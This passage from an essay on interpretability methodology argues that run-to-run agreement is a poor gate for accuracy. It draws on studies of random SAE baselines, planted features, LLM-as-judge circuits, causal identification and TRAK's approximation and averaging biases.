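| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, but their summary takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches on all of them. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better every time on explained variance, 21 times on probing and 20 times on editing. Guessing already gives 0.5 on probing, and an edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5 on editing because it would leave all the other facts intact, so the 0.554 for fixed random directions is poor.

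The second baseline is harder to dismiss. Its automatic descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, and its editing score was slightly higher than the trained SAE's. Its directions are less random than they sound, because a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. But raising the required cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum to 0.31, and editing still scored 0.681. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

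Requiring scores to agree across runs would not help, because the baselines' scores were about as steady across three seeds as the trained SAE's. Requiring features to match would work better, since two SAEs with independently drawn random directions would have almost no matching features. However, this check would fail if the runs shared their initial directions and differed only in data order, because the fixed directions would then match perfectly.

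### Planted features

Besides testing a method on a null model, where there is nothing to find, researchers can plant a known answer and measure how much of it the method misses. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A feature's frequency depends on the data, so SAEs trained with other seeds would probably miss the same rare features, and comparing runs cannot reveal a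 feature that all of them miss.

Planted cases may not resemble real ones. TopK looks nearly perfect in one version of this experiment and mediocre in the other. Its advantage disappeared on real activations from Gemma, where TopK SAEs with frozen parts were again competitive with trained ones. The planted features were also independent of one another, unlike the features of a real model.

### A repeatable circuit that restores almost nothing

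Language models often act as judges that rate other models' answers. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits behind such ratings in five open models and five tasks. Their gradient-based method is similar to edge attribution patching (EAP) but also tracks connections between different positions in the text.

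To test a circuit, the researchers ran the model on one text while setting the circuit's edges to their values from a text with the opposite rating. They measured how much of the gap between the two ratings this recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of it. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, 100 edges recovered 95% for grammar and 25 edges recovered 96% for logical consistency. But in the same model, even 200 edges recovered almost none of the gap when the task was rating the helpfulness of answers (RewardBench) or the positivity of reviews (Yelp).

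The search results on those two tasks were still partly repeatable. Circuits from two halves of the data had a Jaccard index of 0.256 on RewardBench and 0.224 on Yelp, while random circuits had between 0.005 and 0.068. Each circuit had 200 edges, so the two halves' circuits shared about 82 edges on RewardBench and 73 on Yelp. Both results would fail the proposed 0.8 threshold but pass one set at three times chance.

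Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failure to entanglement, meaning that judging shares pathways with other abilities in this model. When they deleted the components that the model used for judging in more than one output format, its accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%. Deleting equally many random components lowered it only to 56%. However, the deleted components came from the circuits for grammar, logical consistency and sentence similarity. Each of these circuits recovered nearly all of the rating gap, so entanglement in them does not explain why the other two circuits failed. The gradient estimates might also have been wrong in the same way on both halves of the data.

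Near-zero recovery does not prove that the edges are irrelevant either. If a rating depends on a thousand edges working together, restoring 200 of them may do nothing. Removing the edges from an otherwise intact run would test whether they are necessary, although backup pathways could mask the effect.

The conclusion drawn from a successful intervention can still be wrong. Lin and Liu argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". Patching, for instance, assumes that the new value does not activate a normally dormant pathway. They describe a study in which patching the expected direction changed the model's behaviour, but so did activating a perpendicular one. None of the ten papers they chose to audit had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five used a measure such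 as faithfulness as causal support without separating validation from identification, and three did so in part.

An intervention also has to test the claim the researcher wants to make. Qiao and colleagues therefore perturb an input to check a claim about how predictions respond to that input, but remeasure independently trained models to check a claim about internal representations.

### What more TRAK models leave in place

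Theory can sometimes show which errors will survive averaging. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the approximations in TRAK one by one. It compares a related case, where the test example is identical to the training example, with an unrelated case, where the two are independent.

Let *n* be the number of training examples and *s* the length of the true parameter vector, which the theory assumes is large. Ignoring smaller factors, the true influence is about *s*²/*n* in the related case and at most about *s*/*n* in the unrelated case. In both cases, treating the network as linear can introduce an error as large as the influence itself. The leave-one-out approximation adds a much smaller error, which is negligible for large *n*.

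The random projection shrinks the scores. If it reduces *d* parameters to *k* numbers, it multiplies related scores by about *k*/*d* and unrelated ones by only about √(*k*/*d*). The ratio between them therefore falls from *s* to

*s* √(*k*/*d*)

With *s* = 100, keeping one number in 100 reduces the ratio from 100 to 10. Keeping one in 10,000 reduces it to 1, at which point TRAK's scores no longer distinguish related examples from unrelated ones.

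In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the related scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.49 after linearisation, and 0.42 when the projection kept only 20 numbers. Linearisation also made the related scores about 60–80% too large.

New projection seeds correct neither the linearisation error nor the average shrinkage. Whether these errors matter depends on the claim. If every score is 70% too large, the top ten stays the same, but a claim that removing a document would raise the loss by 0.01 is wrong. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate highly influential examples from weak ones if *k* is large enough, but does not preserve their exact ranking.

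TRAK also averages over several trained models, but the way it averages introduces its own bias, which adding more models does not remove. Each score is the product of two factors, and TRAK averages the factors separately before multiplying them. Suppose both factors are 1 in half of the models and 3 in the other half. The average product is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the product of the averages is 2 × 2 = 4.

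Averaging the products directly removes this bias but not the linearisation error. It also lets each projection be smaller, because the condition for separating related from unrelated examples then depends on *k* times the number of models. The main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't cover many modern neural networks.

### Other methods and other settings

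A second method can reveal a bias even when the true answer is unknown. Suppose two methods measure the same target quantity, which has a variance of 1. Each method has a bias with a variance of 4, and averaging has removed the run noise. If the biases are unrelated, the methods correlate at only 1/5, or 0.2, although each method's averaged results are almost identical when repeated. If three quarters of the bias variance is common to both, perhaps because both overrate long documents, the correlation is (1 + 3)/5, or 0.8. The auditor might take this as confirmation that the methods are accurate, but each would still correlate with the target at only 0.45.

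Two methods can easily share an assumption. Feldhus and colleagues repeated their search for judge circuits in two models, using a variant that calculates the backward pass differently but defines an edge's score the same way. They found the same broad region of the network, but an error in the part that both methods share would appear in both results. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, is a more independent check, but it takes so much compute that they compared it on only a few prompts from one pair of tasks.

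Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. The differences between attribution methods in *Explanation Bias is a Product* show that at least one adds a bias, but not which is closer to the truth. Other methods, such as influence functions and TracIn, may disagree without either being wrong because they measure different things.

Another option is to vary something that the runs normally share, such as the concept images, the prompt templates or the method's settings, so that part of the shared bias shows up as disagreement between runs. In the opening example, suppose half of the bias variance comes from one such choice. If each run makes that choice independently, the correlation between runs falls from 0.95 to 3/5.25, or 0.57, which is a better guide to the quality of the scores. Averaging over many choices then raises the highest possible correlation with the target from 0.45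 to 0.58.

This works only for choices that somebody thinks to vary, and the options may all bias the result in the same direction. For example, the localisation in Langevin sampling caused one error when loose and another when tight.

### Agreement as a first filter

Defenders of the agreement requirement can accept all of this and still want to apply it first. If two runs correlate at 0.04, the limit of √*r* from the first section means neither can correlate with the target at more than 0.2. Reruns often take less work than interventions or planted tests, and there is little point in validating a score that changes from run to run.

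*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that reproducible, robust interpretability may ultimately lead to faithfulness. Its example is the claim that a model chose a masculine word because the sentence referred to a doctor. An explanation would support this claim only if it held up on data unlike the model's training data. This test is much stricter than requiring agreement between seeds, because it changes the data, which reruns usually share.

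The limit of √*r* applies to a single run, but a researcher may report an average. The table compares the biased method from the start of this section with an unbiased one whose run noise has a variance of 4. Agreement is the correlation between two independent averages, and accuracy is the correlation between one average and the target.

| Runs averaged | Biased method: agreement | Accuracy | Unbiased method: agreement | Accuracy |
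|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A gate of 0.8 on single runs would keep the biased method and reject the unbiased one, although the unbiased method is already slightly more accurate after one run and twice as accurate after 16. Applying the gate to the average of 16 runs would accept both methods but give no reason to prefer the unbiased one.

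Leave-one-out retraining is a real example of a noisy, unbiased method. Suppose the true effects of the auditor's documents have a standard deviation of 0.002, and each measured effect has noise of 0.07, as in the earlier example. Two runs would correlate at less than 0.001, and the auditor would need just over 300 runs to get more accurate results than the biased method gives. Pairing the seeds could reduce the noise to 0.007. Single runs would then correlate at about 0.08, which would fail almost any gate, but four runs would be enough to beat the biased method. Those four runs would still require training about 4,000 models, so the auditor might reasonably settle for a biased method that needs less compute and check its top-ranked documents by retraining without them.

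The gate does more harm if researchers use it to choose or tune methods, because they can easily increase agreement by adding bias. Suppose an unbiased method has a noise variance of 1, so that *r* is 0.5 and one run correlates with the target at 0.71. If researchers add a multiple of each document's length to its score, and this added term has a variance of 8, *r* rises to 0.9 but the correlation with the target falls to 0.32. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a reporting checklist for feature attributions that guards against this by requiring a measure of faithfulness and a randomisation check alongside any measure of stability.
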